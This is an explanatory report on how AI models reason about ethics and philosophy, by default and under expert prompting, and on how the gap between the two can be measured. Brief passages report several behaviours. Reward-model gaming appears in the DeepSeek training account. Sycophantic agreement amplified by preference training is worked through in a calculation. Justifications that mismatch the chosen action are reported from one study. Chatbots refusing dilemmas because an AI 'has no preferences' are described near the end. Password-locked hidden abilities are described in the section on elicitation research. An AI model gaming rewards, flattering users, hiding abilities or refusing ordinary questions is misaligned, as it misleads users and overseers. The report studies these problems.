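# How well AI models reason by default and under expert prompting in ethics, philosophy and other domains without ground truth

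## Bare questions, skilled prompts and domains without an answer key

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People bring moral and philosophical questions to chat products built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and how well the model reasons depends partly on how they ask. *Default behavior* is how a model responds to a plain question under its provider's standard settings and instructions. *Elicitation* is any effort to get better performance from the same model. The *elicitation gap* is the difference in quality between default and elicited answers to the same questions. In arithmetic the gap is easy to see because answers are right or wrong. Ethics and philosophy have no answer key, so the size of the gap is hard to establish, and it is unclear how much weight it deserves.

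Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is whichever one produces the greatest total well-being. One user might type only "Is utilitarianism correct?" A moral philosopher might instead state the position that in any choice affecting a finite number of people, the right option is the one with the greatest total well-being. She would then ask for the single most damaging objection to this position, the utilitarian's best reply, and a judgment on whether the objection survives the reply. She would also paste in a few good and bad criticisms of other positions, with a note on what makes them good or bad.

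The bare question may well produce a tidy survey of what utilitarians hold and some familiar objections, ending with a remark that philosophers disagree. All of it may be true. The philosopher may get one objection worked out in full, and she can tell whether it applies to the position she stated. An objection about infinite quantities of well-being would not, for instance, because she ruled that case out. But she did some of the work herself, so it is hard to say how much of the better answer came from the model.

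### How a chat model comes to answer as it does

In *pretraining*, the first stage of building a chat model, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. That text presumably contains both careful philosophy and much bad philosophy, and the training rewards predicting both. For this reason, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, expected more powerful models to have greater philosophical ability but thought drawing it out might take some effort.

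A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this in GPT-3. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank competing outputs. It trained GPT-3 to imitate the sample answers, trained a separate "reward model" to predict which output a contractor would prefer, and then adjusted GPT-3 until its outputs scored well with the reward model. Contractors preferred the result to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when the original was given examples in its prompt, so in this case training improved the default more than that prompting improved the original model. But the reward is based on readers' preferences, and readers can prefer an answer for reasons other than the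 quality of its argument.

More recently, developers have added a training stage that teaches models to reason at length before they reply. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave a model problems in mathematics, coding and logic, rewarded it for correct final answers in the required format, and put no constraint on its reasoning. The responses grew longer, and accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This method needs answers that a computer can check. For general queries, the company instead used reward models meant to capture human preferences. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because it had found that more steps could lead the model to game the reward.

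### Methods of elicitation

The simplest method is an instruction, such as the philosopher's demand for one objection. It can go in the user's message or in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a provider or developer places before that message. A *role prompt* assigns the model an identity ("You are an expert economist"). Role prompts are popular, but there is little evidence that they help. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 open-ended questions to a small model, GPT-4o mini, with and without expert roles, and had another model grade the answers on a five-point scale. With the most carefully matched roles, the average grade for expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, while the overall average barely changed. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found in *Principled Personas* that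 expert roles usually help or make no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in the role description can lower a model's performance by almost 30 percentage points.

A *few-shot prompt* includes worked examples of the task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples and then a new case to complete, without changing the model's weights. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) suggests that the examples mostly indicate which task the user has in mind, rather than teaching the model how to do it. A handful of sentence pairs cannot teach anyone French, so a model that translates after seeing them must be using vocabulary and grammar already in its weights. The word "elicitation" similarly implies that the ability is already in the model. The philosopher's sample criticisms are harder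 to explain this way, because they convey her own standard of what counts as a good objection.

*Chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. A user can get it by giving examples that include worked-out reasoning, or by asking for it. *Thinking mode* is a setting in which a model trained to reason at length does so before replying, even if the user doesn't ask.

Multi-step scaffolds are programs that call the model several times on one problem. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) describes several designs. One samples many lines of reasoning and takes the majority answer, another explores a tree of partial solutions and backs out of dead ends, and others split a problem into smaller ones. Majority voting suits arithmetic much better than philosophy, since a program can easily count identical numbers but not essays that agree about free will.

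The last method is light fine-tuning, a small amount of further training that does change the model's weights. According to Brown and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Training counts as elicitation only if it is slight enough to bring out an existing ability without teaching a new one, and nobody has a precise test for that.

### The gap in arithmetic

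The best-known demonstration dates from 2022. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, took a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions and began its answers with the sentence "Let's think step by step." Once the model had written out some reasoning, a further prompt asked for the final answer. On MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a more difficult set of grade-school problems, it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. The weights were the same throughout, so whatever produced the higher scores was already in the model when it was getting four problems in five wrong. Kojima and colleagues also tried the same model with examples in the prompt:

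| What the model received | MultiArith (% correct) | GSM8K (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| The question and a cue for the answer | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight solved examples with working | 93.0 | 48.7 |

On MultiArith, the gap is 16, 61 or 75 points, depending on how much effort the experimenter puts into the prompt. Wording also matters, so an elicited score is only the best that anyone has found so far. "Let's think" alone reached only 57.5%, while *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used an automated search to find a longer version of the sentence that reached 82.0%.

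Asking a model to reason step by step was a skilled prompt in 2022, but later models do it by default. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 29 open-weight models on GSM8K. When the prompt didn't mention showing work, nearly every reply was longer than the few words needed for a bare answer. When the prompt forbade showing work, about a third still were. Three leading developers no longer let users turn off reasoning in their flagship models.

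The default has also become harder to define. Ariel and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to a commercial model, Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off. Step-by-step prompting scored 2.7 points higher than asking for the answer alone, and 16.0 points higher than a baseline in which they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off a few words later. Kojima and colleagues' baseline was not quite a bare question either, since it ended with a cue that prompted the model to give a number immediately.

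More elaborate prompting doesn't always help either. Khan wrote a set of strict rules for word problems, including a ban on using outside common sense. On a sample of 100 problems, the rules raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 93% with plain step-by-step prompting to 97%. On the full set of 1,317, they lowered the newer GPT-5's accuracy from 96.4% to 94.0%. Khan attributes the drop to GPT-5 reading the problems too literally.

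### Questions without ground truth

Every percentage in the arithmetic results depends on *ground truth*, an agreed correct answer that anyone can check a response against. But matching an answer key can be a poor measure of reasoning. Kojima and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting did not improve accuracy on everyday common-sense questions, although many of the model's written chains of reasoning looked sensible. When asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned that it would be in a child's room, which is in a house, and answered "house", but the answer key had "child's room".

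Philosophy doesn't have even a flawed answer key. Cooper and colleagues call a question *conceptual* if it has no accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method of resolution, but people can still make progress on it by weighing arguments. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, but hard empirical questions, such as whether a given chemical causes cancer, are not. Many subjects include both kinds. In voting theory, for example, a mathematician can prove that a set of requirements is inconsistent, but no proof settles which requirements a fair voting rule should meet.

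An evaluator cannot score an answer by its conclusion. Competent philosophers disagree about utilitarianism, for example, so marking a model down for accepting or rejecting it would only record the evaluator's own view. Experts agree more about arguments, according to Cooper and colleagues, and datasets of expert-rated arguments build on this idea. Supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can both grant that an objection from infinite well-being is serious against an unrestricted version and nearly irrelevant to one that covers only finite cases. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) similarly object that moral tests too often score verdicts and use scenarios with the morally important features already picked out. They would also test whether a model identifies those features for itself, how it weighs them, and whether it notices that it lacks information.

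Without an answer key, evaluators usually score responses against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reexamines MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with rubrics written by professional philosophers. On 100 of the dilemmas, open-ended answers from three leading models scored between 68% and 72%. When asked to write a rubric for each dilemma instead, the same models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar conclude that poor elicitation had hidden much of the models' ability.

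That may be right, but Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that listing considerations is a different task from organizing them into a reasoned answer. Mistral 7B, a small and early model, covered 86% of the points, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Listing points is probably fairly easy, since it is hard to believe that Mistral 7B reasons better about ethics. Zhu and Lazar also changed the scoring standard. They judged that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule on generality, and when they rewrote them, model scores rose by 18.4 points on average.

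Without an answer key, a fluent answer can also pass for a good one. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gave moral dilemmas to 13 models and classified their justifications by stage of moral development. The models overwhelmingly used the language of the two highest stages, where people appeal to general principles, regardless of model size or prompt. In some models, the stated justification did not match the chosen action. A reader who graded the prose alone would have rated nearly all of them highly. Because a moral argument can't be checked like a sum, grading it takes a reader who can find flaws in well-written reasoning.

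### Capability and propensity

A model's *capability* is what it can do under suitable conditions, and its *propensity* is what it tends to do under ordinary ones. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes a definition, proposed by philosophers, on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Trying is an odd notion to apply to software, and in practice evaluators use elicitation instead. Success under elicitation is stronger evidence that a model has a capability than failure is that it lacks one. If a model produces a first-rate objection under expert prompting, and the expert did not supply the objection, then the model can produce one, but a failure may only mean that the expert used the wrong prompt.

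Propensities can worsen the results of a capable system. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, imagine a system that is excellent at assigning staff to tasks but is biased by age or gender, so it makes worse assignments than it could. They also point out that more capability generally improves results, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. A system might have to choose between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The even chance is worth the most on average, at $15, but an overcautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500. Hedging on philosophical questions probably works in a similar way, since a model is little use if it never commits itself and will often be wrong if it always does.

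A model's default behavior is mainly evidence of its propensities, while its performance under expert prompting is mainly evidence of its capabilities. A poor default answer doesn't show whether propensity or capability is at fault. This report therefore asks how to measure the gap between default and elicited performance when there is no answer key and the expert may be supplying part of the answer, and which of the two should guide judgments of safety and trust. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, note that the European Union's code of practice for AI already directs evaluators toward propensities. A member of the public who asks a chatbot for moral advice will get its default behavior. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, have a different user in mind: they hope models will help researchers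 work out how to reduce the risks of AI itself, and those researchers can put as much effort into a prompt as the problem deserves.

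## What the gap is and how it could be measured

Some notation makes the elicitation gap easier to pin down. Let Q(m, p, x) be the quality of the answer that model m gives to question x under prompt p, averaged over repeated runs because answers vary. Then:

- Default performance, D, is the average of Q over the questions and over the prompts that people really use.
- Elicited performance, E(B), is the average of Q over the same questions with the best prompts that someone finds within an effort budget B, such as ten hours of a philosopher's time or 20 attempts.
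- The elicitation gap is G(B) = E(B) − D.

"The best prompts" could mean one prompt for all the questions or a different prompt for each. Suppose one prompt scores 0.8 on a question about free will and 0.4 on a question about punishment, and another prompt does the reverse. Either prompt averages 0.6 across both questions, so a developer who has to choose one as a system prompt gets 0.6. A philosopher who works on one question at a time can use the better prompt for each and average 0.8.

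The meaning of E(B) also depends on whether "best" describes a past test or future use. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the score of the prompt that happened to win a test from the average score that the same search procedure would achieve on new questions. The second is the better reading of E(B), because anyone who plans to use the prompt cares about new questions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) sets a stricter standard for capability: the average score over many prompts must stay well above a baseline and hold up under small changes of wording. A model that answers very well under only one unusual wording could have a high E(B) and still fail that standard.

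### Why the gap has no single value

The gap depends on the model's budget, which can be a limit on length as well as on effort. *Mind the Cap* (2026) compares models that reason in a given language with the same models using a translation step, on problems with whole-number answers. It measures the difference in accuracy as a function of how many tokens (words or word fragments) count toward the score, from 64 to 1,024. An answer that is incomplete at the cutoff scores zero, and some languages need more tokens than English for the same text, so part of the gap at a short limit comes from unfinished answers. A 100-word limit on an ethics essay would probably have a similar effect, since it leaves no room for both an objection and a reply.

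The gap also depends on whose prompts count as the default. Suppose 90% of users type a bare question and get answers that score 0.5 for quality, while 10% write careful prompts and get 0.8. The average score is 0.53. If an expert reaches 0.85, the gap is 0.32 for users as a whole, 0.35 for those who type bare questions and 0.05 for those who write careful prompts.

A prompt can also lower a model's expertise below its default level. In *Prompting invokes expert-like downward shifts in multimodal models' conceptual hierarchies*, Leong and Lake asked GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, to name pictured objects. Human bird experts tend to say "robin" where other people say "bird", and GPT-4V's names became more specific in the same way when the system prompt described an expert. But when prompted as a bird expert, it used the general word "dog" more often than it did by default.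 Leong and Lake conclude that the default model had a middling level of expertise, which a prompt could raise or lower.

The choice of scale can change which model has the larger gap. Suppose expert prompting raises model A from 50 to 70 points out of 100 and model B from 80 to 95. A's gap is larger in points (20 versus 15), but expert prompting removes 40% of A's shortfall from a perfect score and 75% of B's, so B's gap is larger by that measure. A point on an arithmetic test corresponds to a fixed number of correct answers, but on a five-point scale for philosophical arguments, nobody knows whether the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. A figure for the elicitation gap means little unless it is reported with the budget, default prompts and scale used to measure it.

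### Selection bias

Searching for a good prompt can itself inflate the measured gap. Suppose someone tries 20 equally good prompts on a single question, and the grader's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, vary randomly around the true quality with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.87 on average, so the top-scoring prompt would look about 1.87 × 0.1, or 0.19, better than the average prompt by chance alone.

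Averaging each prompt's scores over 50 questions divides the noise by √50, about 7.1, which reduces the illusory gap to about 0.026. The illusory gap grows with the number of prompts, and with 100 prompts and a single question it would be about 0.25.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from James Smith and Robert Winkler in which three options are all worth zero. If the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

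Choosing the prompt on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other half removes the bias. With 25 questions in each half, the winning prompt scores about 0.037 too high on the questions used to choose it, but that luck doesn't carry over, so the expected bias on the other 25 is zero. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the model's weights never change during such a search. Separate questions are still needed because the prompt was chosen using the first half.

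Splitting the questions makes the estimates less precise. The standard error is 0.02 for an average of 25 scores and about 0.028 for the difference between the winning prompt and a default prompt on the same questions, so a real gap of 0.03 would be easy to miss. But only the winning and default prompts need scoring on the second half, so the test takes 550 graded answers instead of the 1,000 needed to score 20 prompts on all 50 questions.

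Real prompts do differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the part that isn't. With fresh questions for the selection, the expected overstatement is

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores across candidates, κ is the expected maximum for that number of candidates (1.87 for 20), and h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the noise. Then h² is one half and σ is about 0.14, so the best of 20 prompts looks about 0.26 better than average and really is about 0.13 better.

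Trying a single change and keeping it only if it seems to help is also risky. Suppose a new instruction lowers quality by 0.1, and the noise again has a standard deviation of 0.1. The instruction will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. According to the same paper's calculation, the test overstates the instruction's effect by about 0.15 on average in those cases, so a harmful instruction appears to raise quality by about 0.05.

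Zhang and colleagues fix a shortlist of prompts, repeatedly split the questions into a part for choosing and a part for scoring, and average the results. In their experiments with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, reporting the winning prompt's score on the questions used to choose it could be too optimistic and could change the verdict on whether a tuned prompt beat the default. However, their method doesn't quite measure the best prompt's performance, because it gives every prompt on the shortlist some weight. With their standard setting, prompts that score 0.60 and 0.50 would get weights of about 52% and 48%, so the result can be closer to the shortlist's average than to what a user would get from its best prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that what their method measures can differ from the best prompt's performance.

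In philosophy, people often select answers informally by rerunning a question until they like the result, and the person who selects the answer usually grades it too. A second philosopher could grade the chosen answer without knowing how many others there were. This would address luck but not bias, since a grader who always prefers long answers will prefer them on any set of questions.

### The attribution problem

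Even a gap measured on fresh questions may come from what the prompt supplies rather than from the model's own ability. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's answer is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add, because the prompt supplied it.

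An expert's prompt can do the same thing less obviously. The question "Does this argument still work if the population is infinite?" contains most of an objection. In a longer conversation, the expert also decides which of the model's ideas to pursue, tells it when a draft has gone wrong and stops when the result is good. The final text may not show how much her judgment contributed. This may also be true of published work, including a journal article written by Claude.

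Holtzman and Tan argue in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that a language model is a probability distribution, which needs a prompt and a method of choosing words to become a complete system that anyone can evaluate. They compare this to testing a program's speed, which requires the program and particular hardware. On this view, a prompt doesn't get in the way of measuring the model itself, and if a better prompt gives better results, that is a capability of the system that includes the prompt.

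This seems right for a prompt that someone can write once and reuse. But if each new question needs a new insight from a philosopher, the philosopher is part of the system that produces the good answers, and a user without one can't expect the same results. Harding and Sharadin draw a similar distinction between what a model can do and what a user can do with it. Several controls would help separate the two.

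One control is to have the expert finalize her prompts before she sees the questions. She can then supply a method, such as asking for the strongest objection and checking whether it applies, but not the objection itself. This control probably underestimates what she could achieve with a tailored prompt. It can also fail if she can guess the topics, because a general instruction to consider infinite populations is a strong hint on any question about total well-being.

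A grader could also score the prompt text alone, as if it were an answer. If the prompt already contains most of the points that earned the final answer its grade, the model deserves little credit for them. But a short hint may score badly as an essay and still contain the crucial step, so a low grade for the prompt doesn't prove that the model came up with the reasoning itself.

The most informative control may be to cross prompters with models, so that an expert and a novice each prompt a strong model and a weak one. Suppose the expert gets 75 points out of 100 from the strong model and the novice gets 50. The weak model can help to explain the difference, as these invented scores illustrate:

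| Model | Novice's prompt | Expert's prompt, if it supplies the insight | Expert's prompt, if it draws on the model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 55 | 35 |
| Strong | 50 | 75 | 75 |

If the expert's prompt raises both models' scores by 25 points, the simplest explanation is that it contains ideas even a weak model can repeat. If it raises the weak model's score by 5 points and the strong model's by 25, the strong model is probably contributing something the weak one lacks. The difference in gains isn't enough to establish this, because a weak model may fail to follow a long prompt, even one that contains the whole argument, and because the comparison depends on the scoring scale.

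Another test is to give the model bad help. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) tests models that handle images as well as text on a task in three conditions: with no help on the earlier steps, with correct versions of those steps, and with false versions. A philosophical version would put a promising but mistaken objection in the prompt. If the model develops it as confidently as it develops a good objection, the quality of the result depends on the prompter's judgment. A model that rejects the bad objection and finds a better one has shown some judgment of its own.

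### When training reveals an ability and when it teaches one

Fine-tuning raises the attribution problem again, because training examples can supply an insight just as a prompt can. Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as strictly a different model. But if a very small amount of fine-tuning is enough to produce an ability, they treat that as indirect evidence about the original model, because so little training is unlikely to have created the ability from nothing. The amount of training needed could also measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

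*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions in a typical model, can close up to half of a performance gap.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring the information that a model absorbs from its training examples. Before each training step, the model assigns a probability to the correct label for the next example. The less likely it considered that label, the more bits it takes to encode. Excess description length adds up these costs over all the examples and subtracts what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

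EDL = (total cost of the labels during training) − n × (average cost of a new label after training)

Suppose a model takes 5, 1, 1 and 1 bits to encode four examples during training, and the finished model still takes 1 bit to encode each new example. The model has absorbed 8 − 4 = 4 bits, all from the first example. A single example can supply that many bits even if its label is just "yes" or "no". If a model already has 16 skills it could apply, an example that fits only one of them supplies log₂ 16 = 4 bits about which to use.

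A model absorbs little information in total when training elicits an ability it already has, and each further example adds less. When training teaches something new, the information absorbed per example may rise at first. Donoway and colleagues tested this by teaching models a skill such as multiplication in advance. They report that later training on a task that used the skill needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information. *Bits That Count* reports the same broad pattern in arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning, with elicitation sometimes needing only one example.

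The measure is less useful for philosophy because it shows how much better a model predicts labels, but not why. If the labels are one philosopher's grades, a few bits might be enough to convey her taste for short sentences or a certain style of counterexample. The model's grades would improve with so little information that training would seem to have uncovered an ability to reason. Donoway and colleagues also note that the result depends on the training algorithm and that their analysis covers only training on labelled examples.

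In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) avoid some of this uncertainty by building models whose hidden abilities they already know. They train a model to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, then test whether elicitation methods can recover it without the password. Because the model already has the ability, success can't be due to teaching alone. But the methods that recover a deliberately hidden ability may differ from those that bring out an ability a chat model just doesn't use by default.

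In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) instead ask whether a model could produce a behavior within a practical budget. Without the budget, the test would be too easy to pass, because a language model gives almost every string of words some tiny probability. They call the behaviors that pass the model's accessible support. Some are common under ordinary sampling, some are rare but appear after many attempts, and some require a series of unlikely steps. Training that makes accessible behaviors more frequent is elicitation, and training that makes new ones accessible is creation.

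A good deal of training that looks like discovery is elicitation on this account. Developers who train a model with rewards often add a penalty for straying from the original model. For two possible answers a and b, the ideal result of such training is

log(new odds of a over b) = log(old odds of a over b) + (reward of a − reward of b) / β

where β is the strength of the penalty. If a model originally gives a bland survey 1,000 times as often as a penetrating objection, the objection needs a reward advantage of about 6.9β to become equally common. A slightly larger advantage makes it the usual answer. Users would see a sudden improvement, although the original model could already produce the objection.

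Li and Liu stress that accessibility depends on the budget and on the signal used to evaluate answers. An answer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each sample has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples. A program can check the samples and pick it out if the problem is arithmetic, but in ethics somebody has to read up to 1,000 answers and recognize the good one. An equally probable insight may therefore be accessible in mathematics but out of reach in philosophy, where training that makes it common will look more like teaching.

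### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, the knowledge underlying an ability, from *performance*, what someone does when using it. A fluent speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies this distinction to language models. It fits the elicitation gap well, because default answers are performance and elicitation is an attempt to find the competence behind them.

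Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons between people and machines often ignore the difference between performance and competence. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at puppet shows in which objects float, so they may drop toys only because they control their hands poorly. Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer: limit machines in the ways that humans are limited, limit humans in the ways that machines are, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For instance, some image classifiers label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which seems less bizarre given that they have to choose from a fixed list. When Firestone and a colleague limited people to similar lists, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance.

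By this standard, it is unfair to compare a chatbot's immediate reply with a philosopher's published article, which may have gone through a year of drafts and criticism. A fairer test would give the philosopher a few minutes and no revisions, or give the model several drafts and a critic.

One objection is that the distinction can excuse any failure, because a model's defender can always say that the competence is there and some constraint kept it from showing. Firestone admits that the theoretical status of the distinction is under debate, but his examples suggest a reply. Someone who blames a constraint has to name it, remove it and see whether the failure persists. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, which could be due to their vocal tracts, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim with humans and taught him sign language. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, which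 is much better evidence that he lacked the competence than the failure to speak. Firestone gives a similar example from machine vision, in which one task was to judge whether two shapes were the same. People learned it from six examples, while the best network of a certain type was still near chance after a million.

The reply works less well for moral reasoning, because it isn't clear which constraints are incidental. A short word limit probably is. But suppose a model overlooks a conflict of interest until the prompt mentions it. If noticing what matters is part of moral competence, as Kilov and colleagues argue, then mentioning the conflict does part of the task for the model rather than removing an incidental constraint.

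### What a model can do if it "tries"

Harding and Sharadin try to define competence precisely enough to test it. On their account, a model can do something if there are background conditions, including a prompt, under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They don't assume that models have intentions, so they count an output as an attempt at a task if aiming at that task best explains the output. A simple test is to vary the input and check that the output changes when the task changes but not when only irrelevant details do.

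The model told to output 57 fails this test because it still outputs 57 when the question changes to 24 + 34. An evaluator following Harding and Sharadin would throw out such answers and count successes only among real attempts. The test can also catch prompts that supply the answer. Suppose a prompt suggests an objection from infinite populations, and the evaluator then restricts the position to finite populations. A model that repeats the objection anyway was following the hint instead of evaluating the position. The test is harder to run on essays than on sums, since the wording changes every time and somebody has to judge whether the argument is the same.

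The account also explains why elicitation methods work differently. According to Harding and Sharadin, worked examples in a prompt can get a model to attempt the right task, while step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Training on human preferences mostly changes which tasks the model attempts. A chat model that answers a hard moral question with a neutral survey of views may not be attempting judgment at all, in which case its default answers are weak evidence of how well it could judge.

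The standard objection to conditional accounts of ability is that an agent might be unable to try, even if it would succeed if it did. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. The model might still be able to succeed if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin reply that they can also require some suitable action to be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a reasonable probability of producing an output that counts as that action. This handles the example, but because availability comes in degrees, an evaluator has to decide how improbable an attempt can be before the model no longer has the ability, much as Li and Liu have to choose a budget.

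A more important objection for philosophy is that if nobody can say in advance what would count as success, it is hard to see what "it would succeed if it tried" rules out. Harding and Sharadin accept that no benchmark fixed in advance could properly test some abilities, such as making new scientific discoveries or writing beautiful poetry, and original philosophy is probably another. Their account can answer the objection because it doesn't define abilities by benchmarks. A philosopher can often recognize a good objection to a position even if she could not have described it beforehand, and she can check whether the objection changes when the position does. But two philosophers who disagree about whether the objection is good will also disagree about whether the model has the ability.

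## How default answers are made and what ordinary users get

Few people write prompts the way a philosopher would, so most users with a moral question get a chatbot's default answer. The developer has already decided much of what shapes that answer: the text the model learned from, the behavior that later training rewarded, the rules for contested topics, and how long the model reasons before it answers.

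### Why a capable model can answer badly by default

Pretraining teaches a model to continue both good and bad philosophy, so what it writes depends on which kind the prompt resembles. "Is utilitarianism correct?" probably opens more forum threads and homework answers than seminar papers. A prompt that states a precise position and asks for the most damaging objection looks more like the start of good philosophy. Expert prompts had a similar effect on GPT-4V in Leong and Lake's picture-naming experiment, but naming pictures is very different from ethics, and chat training changes how a model responds to a bare question.

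Chat training rewards answers that readers like, and readers may like agreement. Suppose that in 60% of comparisons between two equally good replies, readers prefer the one that agrees with the user over the one that disagrees. A reward model typically turns such comparisons into scores whose difference is the log of the odds, here log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the formula for ideal training given earlier, with a penalty strength β of 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 58. A model that agreed half the time before training would agree about 98% of the time afterward. Real training stops short of this ideal, but it can still turn a mild preference among readers into a strong tendency in the model.

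Cooper and colleagues point out that a stronger model could be a worse judge of arguments than a weaker one if its developer trained it more aggressively to appease users. They also suggest that safety training could make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, which philosophers often have to do. They did not test either possibility.

Training on checkable problems in mathematics and code doesn't directly reward a model for noticing that a dilemma leaves out someone's interests or that a premise is ambiguous. Some of the skill may carry over, since philosophy also needs valid inference, but Cooper and colleagues found that thinking mode did not typically improve models' ratings of arguments. Claude Opus 4 made one of its largest errors by endorsing a bad criticism after very little thought. Worked examples in the prompt got models to reason more thoroughly and avoided some failures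 of this kind, so part of the weakness was in how the models reasoned by default rather than in what they were able to do.

### Developers' rules for contested questions

OpenAI publishes a "formal framework for model behavior" called the Model Spec (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Under it, models should follow a chain of command made up of the spec itself and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI defends this arrangement by appealing to "human autonomy and intellectual freedom".

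Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the headings of the February 2025 version, including "Assume an objective point of view", "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" and "Don't be sycophantic". All three are user-level rules. The rule against gratuitous abuse is also user-level in the October 2025 version (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025), which lets the model insult a user who asks for a roast. Presumably a user can also set aside the objective point of view by asking for a verdict or a one-sided case.

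If so, a balanced survey in reply to "Is utilitarianism correct?" may be exactly what OpenAI intended, rather than a failed attempt at judgment.

An objective model can still take a side on some questions. OpenAI's examples include an acceptable paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful, and refusing to write it is a violation. The model also doesn't have to raise ethical questions. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, a user can get help starting a tobacco company without any unprompted moral comment. This respects the user's choices, but someone who hasn't thought about the ethics of selling tobacco won't get help noticing a problem that a philosopher would ask about.

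The rules also change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 18, 2026 update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and removes outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning. Premises matter a great deal in philosophy. For example, a user who asks why morality depends on religion assumes that it does, and a model that explains why without questioning the assumption makes a mistake.

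Other developers have published rules, including Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, but models don't always follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 did worse at avoiding political manipulation. Even perfect compliance would be weak evidence of good reasoning, because a model can present several views fairly without understanding any of them in depth.

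### System prompts and reasoning effort

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can add its own system prompt, so one model may have many defaults. Researchers often study yet another version, with no system prompt. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* came closer to ordinary use by putting dilemmas to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet through their web pages without changing the settings. The models occasionally declined to answer on the grounds that an AI has no moral preferences, and the researchers then asked them to choose one of the options. This made the answers comparable with people's, but a user who didn't insist would have got only the refusal.

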